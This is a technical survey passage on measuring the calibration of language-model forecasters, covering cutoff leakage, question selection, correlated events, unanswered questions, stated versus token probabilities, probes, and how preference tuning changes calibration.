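Because recent questions are scarce, some researchers use older ones and tell the model to ignore anything it learned later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 477 Metaculus questions, 201 of which had resolved before all the models' cutoffs and 276 after them. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If this instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics.

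The older questions weren't much easier, judging by Metaculus users' Brier scores of 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one. A comparison of two models provides further evidence. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose stated cutoff was September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on events that neither could know.

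Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal the problem. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, models trained to reason did not mention later events in 98.8% of the answers checked, yet their remaining gap was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. Newer models may follow the instruction better, but they would have to pass the same test before anyone could rely on it.

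### How selection distorts calibration without a leak

The way researchers choose questions can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, even if it has no access to the outcomes. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) builds a backtest from Polymarket questions and an archive of Reddit posts. Of the initial 3,427 resolved markets, 83% had resolved no, but the final set has 106 yes and 110 no answers. Balancing the answers stops a model from scoring well by always predicting no, but it also changes how often events happen at each forecast probability.

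If researchers dropped questions at random within the yes group and the no group, this change would multiply the odds of yes by about 4.8. In the final set, events with a true chance of 20% would happen 54% of the time, and those with a true chance of 5% would happen 20% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities would look far too low. An analyst could correct for this by counting each no question about 4.8 times.

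That correction doesn't work for Hindcast, because Ye and colleagues did not choose its markets at random. They used a language model to search for Reddit posts supporting each side, and kept only markets where the posts strongly supported the side that won. They wanted questions on which reading Reddit could help. But suppose the posts strongly favour one side in 100 markets, and that side wins 80 of them. A forecaster who gives the favoured side 80% each time is calibrated. The filter keeps only the 80 wins, so the calibrated forecaster now looks underconfident, and one who always gives the favoured side 99% looks almost perfectly calibrated.

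The set can still help compare how well models use the posts, but not check whether their 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. Selecting markets by the amount of relevant discussion, regardless of which side it favoured, would avoid this problem.

### Ten questions that depend on one event

Suppose a model gives each of 30 events a 90% chance of happening. Twenty are unrelated, and 18 of them happen, as forecast. The other ten are the passage of bills that will all pass if the government survives a confidence vote and all fail if it doesn't. The model gives the government a 90% chance of surviving, but the government loses the vote, so all ten bills fail and only 18 of the 30 events, or 60%, happen.

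The ten bills all depend on a single vote, which had a 10% chance of going against them. All ten fail, so only 18 of the 30 events happen, and the chart shows 60% where the model forecast 90%. Counting the vote once gives 18 successes out of 21, or 86%, which is close to the forecast. Treating the 30 events as independent would wrongly suggest severe overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster would then do this badly less than once in 50,000 sets.

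Linked questions can also reward overconfidence. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a set has a two-thirds chance or a one-third chance. Before the toss is known, the honest forecast for each event is 50%, which gets a log score of 0.69, where lower is better. A forecaster who guesses that the chance is two-thirds and forecasts that for every event averages 0.64 if the guess is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. With many questions, a forecaster who guessed correctly will usually beat the honest one. The top model on a leaderboard may likewise rank first because of a bold guess about an election that affected many questions.

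Using several forecast dates helps if they are far enough apart that no single election is undecided on all of them. Wang and colleagues allowed one main question per family of events and at most two per conflict region, but all their questions share one forecast date.

### When models decline to answer

In two of the four settings that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol answered only 264 or 265 of the 287 questions, mostly because they declined political ones. Wang and colleagues scored each run on the questions the model answered, but for detailed comparisons of search settings they used the 233 questions that every model answered in every setting.

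Missing answers can hide a calibration problem if they are concentrated in one topic. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to each of 60 events. Of the 40 non-political events, 36 happen (90%), and of the 20 political events, 12 happen (60%). Overall, 48 of the 60 happen (80%), so the model is overconfident. If it declines to answer the political questions, only the non-political forecasts are scored, and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

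Counting each unanswered question as a 50% forecast keeps a model from improving its Brier score by declining difficult questions, but it puts forecasts on the calibration chart that the model never made. It is better to leave these substitute forecasts off the chart and report the unanswered questions by topic.

### Checks before trusting a calibration chart

- Compare every resolution date with the models' release dates. If some questions resolved earlier, plot the scores by month. A sudden worsening at a model's own cutoff suggests that it remembered the earlier answers.
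- For each question, ask whether a yes and a no could both have been known by the time of the test.
- Search the question and its background for the answer, then see whether a simple classifier can predict outcomes from the wording alone.
- Run the same questions with a fixed archive and with live search. A large advantage for live search may be due to better sources, but it is a reason to inspect the pages for leaks.
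- Read the reasoning behind very confident forecasts that proved right. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) includes a prompt for this, which asks a model to look for signs such as past-tense descriptions of events after the cutoff. Finding none doesn't prove that nothing leaked.
- Find out which questions the researchers discarded, and whether they or their software knew the outcomes when discarding them.
- Group questions that depend on the same event, and redraw the chart with each group counted once. If an apparent error disappears, it may rest on a single surprise.
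- Check whether the missing answers are concentrated in one topic.

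## Stated probabilities and token probabilities compared

Researchers can get a probability from a language model in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same event. A stated probability, which most papers call verbalized confidence, is a number the model writes in its answer. A token probability comes from the weights the model gives to possible next tokens. Researchers also average repeated answers or train small classifiers on the model's internal activity.

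### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask. For the Bank of Korea question in the first section, a prompt could read:

> Today is 1 July 2026. Will the Bank of Korea keep its base rate at 2.50% at its meeting on 16 July 2026? Consider the reasons for and against. Then write, on the last line, the probability that it will keep the rate at 2.50%, as a whole number from 0 to 100.

The last sentence names the event and doesn't mention confidence, which avoids the ambiguity that probably distorted Nel's results. The method works with any model that returns text.

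Models tend to write familiar values. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that the confidence figures models write are mostly multiples of 5 and mostly between 80% and 100%. Rounding to the nearest 5% matters little in the middle of the scale, because it moves a forecast by at most 2.5 points and adds no more than about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. It matters more near the ends, where 2% has to become either 0% or 5%. The problem is worse on a coarser scale, such as the 1 to 10 scale used in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025), which can't distinguish 2% from 5%.

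Crowding at high values is a more serious problem than rounding. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers per maths problem from three reasoning models. The models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and most of the wrong answers had high confidence too. These figures measure confidence in a chosen answer, so event probabilities may be less crowded.

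### Reading the probability of Yes

If the model has to answer Yes or No, an analyst can read the weight on each word just before the model writes one. Many systems report these weights as natural logarithms. Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.22 for Yes and −1.90 for No. These correspond to probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15, and dividing by their sum gives

P(yes) = e^−0.22 / (e^−0.22 + e^−1.90) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.15) = 0.84.

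The remaining 5% belongs to other tokens. Some may be variants of Yes or No, such as lowercase "yes", and the analyst should add their probabilities to the matching answer before dividing. If Yes and No together have only a small share of the probability, the model was probably about to write something else, and the ratio means little.

The 0.84 means that if someone sampled the answer many times from this point in the text, without adjusting the probabilities, the model would write Yes in 84% of the cases where it wrote either Yes or No. That is a good forecast only if such events happen 84% of the time. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that there is no reason to expect this of a model that should give correct answers. If an event has a 70% chance, always answering Yes is right 70% of the time, while answering Yes in 70% of cases and No in the rest is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the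 time. A model tuned to answer correctly should therefore put nearly all its probability on Yes, even when the right forecast is 70%. On this view, stated and token probabilities measure different things, so a gap between them isn't necessarily an error in either.

Written reasoning widens the gap. The model predicts the next token from text that now includes its reasoning, so the token probability mostly reflects the conclusion it has just written. After a paragraph concluding that the bank will probably hold, Yes is almost the only word that fits. Suppose a model reasons about the same question ten separate times. Seven attempts favour yes, and the token probability of Yes after each is 98%. Three favour no, and the token probability of Yes after each is 2%. The average over all ten is 69%, but an analyst who reads only one attempt gets 98% or 2%.

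### Averaging over number tokens

Token weights can also refine a stated probability. Just before the model writes its number, it may put 50% of its weight on "70", 30% on "80" and 20% on "60". Ordinary output would usually show only 70. The expected value uses all three:

0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 71%.

Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, write the general formula as

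P̂ = Σ e^(wᵢ) Pᵢ / Σ e^(wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the log-probability of the token for the number Pᵢ. They also compute the weighted standard deviation, which is 7 points in this example. It shows how much the model varies between numbers, which may be much less than the forecast's actual error.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probability the model assigns to each whole number from 0 to 100 and rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. This requires all 101 probabilities, which a service that returns only the few most likely tokens does not provide. If a model splits "70" into the tokens "7" and "0", the analyst also has to multiply the two tokens' probabilities.

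The average can only help if the model spreads its probability over several numbers, and often it doesn't. Jhang measured this spread in two OpenAI models that reasoned before giving a number. The entropy of the number's first token was 0.90 bits in one model and 0.68 bits in the other. An even split between two numbers has an entropy of 1 bit, and the 50–30–20 example has about 1.5 bits.

Training can remove the spread altogether. *ConfTuner* tunes models with a version of the Brier score that averages the squared error over all the numbers a model might write. If qᵢ is the weight on number i and η is the true chance that the answer is right, the expected penalty is

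Σ qᵢ(η − i/100)² + η(1 − η).

The penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the number nearest to η. A model trained perfectly on this score would put all its weight on that number, so averaging would change nothing.

### Repeating the question

An analyst who can't see token probabilities can run the prompt many times and count how often the model answers Yes. If the model reasons before answering, this frequency averages over different lines of reasoning, while a token probability from a single run reflects only the reasoning in that run. A precise estimate requires many runs. With ten runs, the measured frequency can only be a multiple of 10%, and if the true frequency is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

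Averaging stated probabilities takes fewer runs than counting yes-or-no answers, because each stated probability carries more information. If the stated probabilities vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 8 points, the mean of ten has a standard error of about 2.5 points. This standard error measures the uncertainty in the model's average answer, which can still be far from the true probability.

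Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, found that forecasts whose repeated answers varied more generally had larger errors. A separate confidence score that the models gave after forecasting was a much noisier indicator of error. Soru and Marshall instead used the least random sampling settings, which kept the numbers within 1% of each other between runs. This makes a test easier to repeat, but it hides the variation without making the forecast more accurate.

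### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between reading the input and writing the output. To train one, researchers leave the model unchanged, run it on thousands of questions with known answers, record the activations, and fit the probe to predict whether each of the model's answers was right.

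*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) suggests that probes can recover information missing from stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, one pattern of activations tracked how often the model answered a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. Another pattern tracked the model's stated confidence, and the two patterns were almost unrelated. The tests used maths and knowledge questions, so they don't show whether models hold similar unused information about future events.

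| Method | What the number means | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | The probability the model writes for the event | Text |
| Yes/No token probability | How often the model would answer Yes from this exact point in the text | Log-probabilities of the answer |
| Average over number tokens | The mean of the numbers the model could write from this exact point | Log-probabilities of the numbers |
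| Frequency of Yes | How often the model answers Yes across separate runs | Text and many runs |
| Mean stated probability | The average number the model writes across separate runs | Text and several runs |
| Probe | The estimated chance of whatever the probe learned to predict, usually that the answer is right | Model weights and resolved questions |

### Early evidence from factual questions

The usual argument for stated probabilities goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which tested five models tuned on human feedback, all long since replaced. It used 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each table cell gives the ECE of the model's answer frequency, then the ECE of its stated confidence.

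| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

Stated confidence had lower error than token probabilities in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but it was still badly calibrated on the science and misconception questions. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each often reduced the error. GPT-4's error fell from 0.201 to 0.056 on the science questions but rose from 0.024 to 0.041 on trivia.

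Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with estimates from repeated sampling, although people often cite this result as a comparison with token probabilities. Many of the models they wanted to test were closed and didn't provide log-probabilities, so they drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. Ten draws give a rough estimate, although doubling the number for ChatGPT made no meaningful difference. The questions also had settled answers, unlike forecasting questions, and the confidence was in the model's own answer.

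Later evidence is mixed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained with reinforcement learning are poor at stating their confidence, and that their token probabilities are usually better. Tian and colleagues' result may therefore not apply to current reasoning models. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities when a model judged which of two answers was better. Over 490 pairs, the average gap between probability and observed frequency was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. In the group with the lowest token probabilities, the model gave the first answer a 3% chance on average, but that answer won 31% of the time.

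### Evidence from resolved events

Few studies compare stated and token probabilities on yes/no questions about events that were later resolved. In the most direct comparison, Dai and colleagues used 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the training cutoffs of all the models tested. They left out sports, weather and cryptocurrency. For three open models, they compared a single stated probability, the mean of ten stated probabilities, and the normalised Yes/No token probability after the model had written a rationale.

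| Model | Method | ECE | Brier score | Right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Stated | 0.119 | 0.157 | 77.7% |
| | Mean of ten | 0.099 | 0.151 | 78.2% |
| | Yes/No token | 0.265 | 0.265 | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Stated | 0.111 | 0.158 | 79.6% |
| | Mean of ten | 0.097 | 0.143 | 81.3% |
| | Yes/No token | 0.230 | 0.232 | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Stated | 0.164 | 0.185 | 75.0% |
| | Mean of ten | 0.148 | 0.169 | 75.5% |
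| | Yes/No token | 0.220 | 0.222 | 77.2% |

Chance alone would give an ECE of only about 0.025 on this many questions, so the token probabilities were clearly much worse calibrated. The scores in the table imply that nearly all of them were close to 0 or 1, which accounts for the poor calibration. If every forecast were exactly 0 or 1, the Brier score and the ECE would both equal the share of wrong answers. Llama's share is 27.4% and both its scores are 0.265, and the two Qwen models show the same pattern. This fits the explanation by Dai and colleagues that the rationale pushes the token probabilities toward 0 or 1.

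Token probabilities ranked the questions about as well as stated ones. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Llama scored 0.656 with token probabilities and 0.655 with stated ones. The extreme token probabilities still contained some information about which events were more likely, so recalibration might correct part of their error.

The result applies to token probabilities taken after a rationale. Dai and colleagues did not report token probabilities taken immediately after the question, which might have been less extreme. They also did not test token probabilities from closed models, which their method can't access. Results from these three models don't show that every token probability is a bad forecast.

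Yuan and colleagues found neither stated nor token probabilities clearly better, but their test, EVOLVECAST, is much less direct. It pairs Metaculus questions with news articles (1,613 pairs) and compares how a model's forecast changes after the news with how the human crowd's forecast changed. The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's forecast 22% to 35% of the time, and token probabilities 21% to 34%. The difference was less than one percentage point for every model.

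These small differences are very weak evidence about calibration, because Yuan and colleagues scored the models against human forecasts instead of outcomes. They also converted the crowd's probability with a formula that turns 100% on the correct outcome into a confidence of only 0.73. The direction scores aren't strictly comparable either, because any change in a stated probability counted as movement, while a token probability had to change by at least 5 points.

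Their token measure is a bigger problem because it averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine of which are formatting with a probability of 99% each, while the word "Yes" has 60%. The average is 95%, and it would be the same if the word were "No". If "Yes" had 90%, the average would be 98%, so a 30-point change in the probability of "Yes" moves the average by only 3 points. The average measures how predictable the wording was, so the lack of a clear winner is not evidence about normalised Yes/No probabilities.

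Soru and Marshall's system generated forecasts in February 2024, and they checked them against outcomes in October. On 72 test events, the system's weighted average over number tokens had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o asked in the ordinary way. But the system also searched for news and trends, and they fitted a correction on other resolved events. Any of these differences could explain the improvement, so the test doesn't show how much the averaging helped.

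### Probes, and forecasts fixed before the reasoning

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested probes on forecasting questions. Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further for forecasting. They sampled ten answers to each of 302 open-ended questions from OpenForesight, the dataset by Chandak and colleagues described in the previous section.

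The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. The model's answers were right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated about 75%. The two methods were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones (scores of 0.756 and 0.758), so the probe's only advantage was better calibration. The difference in ECE was larger with two general-purpose models. It fell from 0.287 with stated confidence to 0.054 with the probe for GLM-4.7-Flash, and from 0.255 to 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air.

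The comparison favours the probe, because the probe was trained on outcomes, while the stated confidence was not recalibrated. For the two GLM models, Sarfati and colleagues trained each probe on 11,835 answers to 3,945 resolved questions. Anyone with that much data could also use it to recalibrate the stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated it in a separate test on competition maths, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence, and got an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

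Sarfati and colleagues also measured how much the written reasoning contributed by giving a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the model an empty reasoning block, so that it had to answer at once. Its stated confidence was nearly the same as with full reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the test questions. On 67% of the questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

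Reasoning increased the token probability of the leading answer on about two-thirds of the questions. But when the model's immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. This helps explain Dai and colleagues' finding that reasoning can leave a stated confidence almost unchanged while making the answer's token probability much more extreme, with little gain in accuracy.

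Both findings have limits for yes/no forecasting. The questions were open-ended, so the probe and the stated confidence estimate how likely the model's own answer is to be right. For yes/no questions, a developer would have to convert the probe's output into an event probability or train a probe on the outcomes. The prompt also already contained the relevant news articles. A model that searches for news while it reasons can find new information, so its forecast may change more.

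### How wording and reasoning change the number

Jhang tested how the wording of evidence affects stated probabilities, using 15 combinations of model and settings, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models gave probabilities for everyday statements before and after reading one further sentence, which some prompts introduced with "Here is something else you learned" and others with "Someone said that". On average, the probabilities moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of the 15 combinations, the shift was significantly smaller, by 2 to 9 points, with the "Someone said that" wording.

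A smaller change may be right, since an unnamed person's claim is weaker evidence than a known fact. The test can't show which wording produces better forecasts, because Jhang's statements had no outcomes to check. It does show that the probability can differ depending on whether the prompt presents the same news as a fact or as a report.

When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, the share of answers at exactly 0% or 100% fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. This might mean less overconfidence or more hedging. In most combinations, the averaged estimates also moved up to 14 points less in response to the new sentence. Reasoning before giving a single estimate had a smaller effect in two OpenAI models. The share of extreme answers fell from 13% to 9% in one and from 18% to 11% in the other, and the average probability dropped by about 2 points.

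Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's error on trivia was 0.068 when it gave its answer and confidence together, but 0.131 when it was asked for its confidence in a second message. Adding reasoning before the answer in the two-message version reduced the error only to 0.110. Miao and Ungar, however, found a disadvantage in combining the tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the internal patterns for accuracy and stated confidence were partly aligned when the model only rated its confidence, but pointed in opposing directions when it also solved the problem. For a yes/no event, the choice between combining and separating the tasks mostly disappears, because the probability is itself the answer.

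A model's written reasoning is an unreliable record of what produced its stated probability. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this changed the stated probability by more than 5 points, but in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning text changed no more than it would between ordinary repeated runs. Removing evidence and asking again is therefore a more reliable way to check what a forecast depends on than reading the explanation.

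### Which method to use

When a developer can see only a model's text output, the best-supported method is to ask for the probability of the named event on a scale from 0 to 100 and average the answers over several runs. Estimating the probability from the share of Yes answers takes many more runs to reach the same precision. A developer who needs to distinguish 1% from 3% should allow decimals so that rounding doesn't remove the difference.

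If log-probabilities are also available, the average over number tokens is easy to add, but there is no good evidence that it improves calibration. A Yes/No token probability is worth testing only if the model answers immediately after the question. If the model has to reason first, the developer should average the token probability over many separate runs or use the stated number instead. Either way, the developer should choose between the methods by testing them on resolved questions.

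Training a probe requires access to the model's weights and several thousand resolved questions. Without those questions, access to the weights is no more useful than access to log-probabilities. A fair test compares the probe with stated probabilities recalibrated on the same questions, because recalibration needs no access to the model's internals and may work just as well.

A calibration result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and method that was tested. A developer who changes the prompt's wording, the number of runs or the point at which the model reasons should repeat the test rather than rely on the old result.

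## Calibration before and after preference tuning

On exam-style questions, base models often give well-calibrated token probabilities, and tuned versions of the same models usually give less well-calibrated ones. How each kind of training works explains much of this difference, and also why neither result automatically applies to forecasts of future events.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

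Pretraining scores a model by log loss, which is the log score applied to every next token in the training text. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose that after the words "The bank left interest rates", the next word is "unchanged" in 60% of the training texts and "at" in the other 40%. A model that gives "unchanged" a 90% probability and "at" the remaining 10% has an average loss of 0.984, and one that splits them 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.696. The lowest possible loss, 0.673, comes from giving them 60% and 40%.

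This doesn't prove that base models are calibrated, because no real model reaches the lowest possible loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue from a weaker condition. If a model's top answer is right only 60% of the time when the model gives it 70% of the weight, a simple rule that shifts some weight away from that answer in those cases would lower the loss. They prove that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule of this kind can lower its loss. They then assume, with only partial proof, that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

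The argument also covers answers that can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the responses by meaning. If 35 of the 50 responses name Paris, in whatever words, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They expect this confidence to be calibrated only if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how often it will give each answer. That is plausible for a capital city but not for a long maths problem, where the answer depends on steps the model hasn't worked through yet.

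### Why matching text is not the same as matching events

Log loss rewards a model for matching its training text, and events don't appear in that text in proportion to how often they happen. Suppose a central bank holds its rate at eight meetings out of ten, and each change gets five times as many articles as each hold. There would be 10 articles about changes for every 8 about holds. A model that matched the articles perfectly would put the chance of a change at 56%, although the rate changes at only 20% of meetings.

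Even a model that had corrected for this would be calibrated only on material like its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues state this condition, and their theory requires it to hold for each set of test questions separately. Trivia questions meet it fairly well because their answers appear in many documents. No document contains the result of next month's vote, so the model has to generalise from earlier votes, and the frequencies of different outcomes may have changed since then.

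Calibration also depends on the form of the question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that their largest base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Its calibration became much worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", because the model avoided that option.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

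In the most common form of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training then raises the language model's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible solution to this trade-off is

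tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward/β),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. For a choice between Yes and No, this is the same as

tuned log-odds = original log-odds + (reward for Yes − reward for No)/β.

Suppose the original probability of Yes is 60%, Yes earns a reward 1 point higher than No, and β is 0.5. The original odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Tuning multiplies them by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, which raises them to 11.1, a probability of about 92%. If the original 60% was calibrated, the tuned 92% is far too high.

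Nothing in the formula rewards calibration, and the kind of calibration error depends on which answers earn the reward. The table compares two rewards with β = 0.5, starting from calibrated probabilities. Under one, Yes always earns 1 point more than No. Under the other, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns nothing, so if the chance of yes is 60%, answering Yes earns 0.6 points on average and answering No earns 0.4.

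| Original probability of Yes | After a fixed advantage for Yes | After a reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 7% |
| 40% | 83% | 31% |
| 60% | 92% | 69% |
| 80% | 97% | 93% |

The fixed advantage raises the model's probability of yes at every level. The reward for correct answers moves low probabilities down and high ones up, making the model overconfident. A smaller β makes this worse. At β = 0.1, the reward for correct answers raises 60% to 92% and 80% to 99.9%. Perfect training would reach these values, but real training usually stops short of them.

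### Rewards for confident wording

Tuning can also change how confident a model's wording is, if raters or reward models score confident-sounding answers higher. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested different wordings with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chat assistant. Plain answers scored 4.03. Adding an expression of certainty lowered the score to 0.82, and adding an expression of doubt lowered it further, to −1.86. The reward scale is arbitrary, so the ranking matters more than the size of the gaps. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite a broader finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct.

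The two kinds of reward should affect forecasts differently. Rewarding the answer itself directly changes the token probabilities of Yes and No, but does not train the model to change the percentage it writes. Rewarding confident wording should raise the stated confidence and have less effect on the Yes and No probabilities measured right after the question. Ordinary preference tuning probably includes both rewards, so a single calibration chart can't show which one caused an error.

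For event forecasts, the effect of wording is harder to predict. Forecasts of 3% and 97% both sound confident, but raters may prefer caution about the future. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the writer gwern noted that GPT-4's stated forecasts in one study were bunched around 60%, and suspected that tuning had made them noncommittal. This is a guess from one chart, but it raises the possibility that preference tuning also produces hedging.

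### The first before-and-after charts

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Calibration improved with model size and with the number of solved examples in the prompt. In what they called a quick experiment, versions tuned with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated, but one adjustment, with the same setting each time, largely fixed the problem on three separate tests.

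The adjustment changed the temperature, a number that controls how extreme a model's probabilities are. For two answers, the adjustment divides the log-odds by the temperature. At the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used, 99% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 71%. This can correct probabilities that are too extreme, but not a bias toward one answer, because it never moves a probability across 50%. In the table above, the fixed advantage for Yes turned 40% into 83%, and a temperature of 2.5 would lower that only to 65%. The adjustment's success therefore suggests that tuning had mostly strengthened the preferences the base models already had. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive tuning might cause damage that this adjustment can't repair. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, later found that predicting a separate temperature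 for each token worked better, because the effect of RLHF varies.

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which charts the calibration of the base and tuned models on the same subset of MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Each chart plots how often a lettered option was correct against the token probability the model gave it. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, and the tuned model's are much further from it. On the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tested, the base and tuned models were equally accurate on average, so the loss of calibration didn't come from a general loss of knowledge.

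OpenAI's comparison covers everything done to GPT-4 after pretraining, so it can't show how much of the change came from training on human preferences. The comparison also uses MMLU, which tests settled facts. A model that knew every answer could assign each one a probability of 100% and be perfectly calibrated, which is impossible for events whose outcomes are still undecided.

### Newer comparisons

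Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the test on six pairs of open models. They also checked whether the worse calibration comes from the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. The table gives the ECE of the token probabilities on MMLU questions.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
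| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised the ECE from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat template raised it further to 0.22. Most of the damage therefore came from the tuning. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points before the template was added. For the tuned Gemma 3 4B with the template, the ECE (0.421), the Brier score (0.416) and the share of wrong answers (0.419) are almost equal, the same sign of near-certain answers as in the results from Dai and colleagues. (The match also implies that these are scores for the chosen answer, although the paper describes scoring all four options.)

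Fifteen of the 18 accuracy figures in the paper's table are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests a test set of about 285 questions. On a test set that small, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance, so most of the base models can't be distinguished from perfectly calibrated ones. The increases in ECE for the Qwen and Gemma models are far too large to be chance, but the increase for Llama 3.1 70B is much less certain.

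Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The tests used two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on school maths problems. The most common of a model's 50 answers was almost always right, but it often made up much less than 100% of them. Base models that reason before forecasting may therefore not be as well calibrated as they are when giving short answers.

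Other tests found that tuning harmed calibration less, or not at all. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base and tuned pairs on classifying user requests, without solved examples in the prompt. Tuning worsened calibration in five pairs and improved it in three. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.396 to 0.329. The lack of examples may explain these improvements. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, base models were better calibrated when the prompt contained examples. Without examples, a base model may fail to recognise the task, and tuning can help with that even if it also makes the probabilities more extreme.

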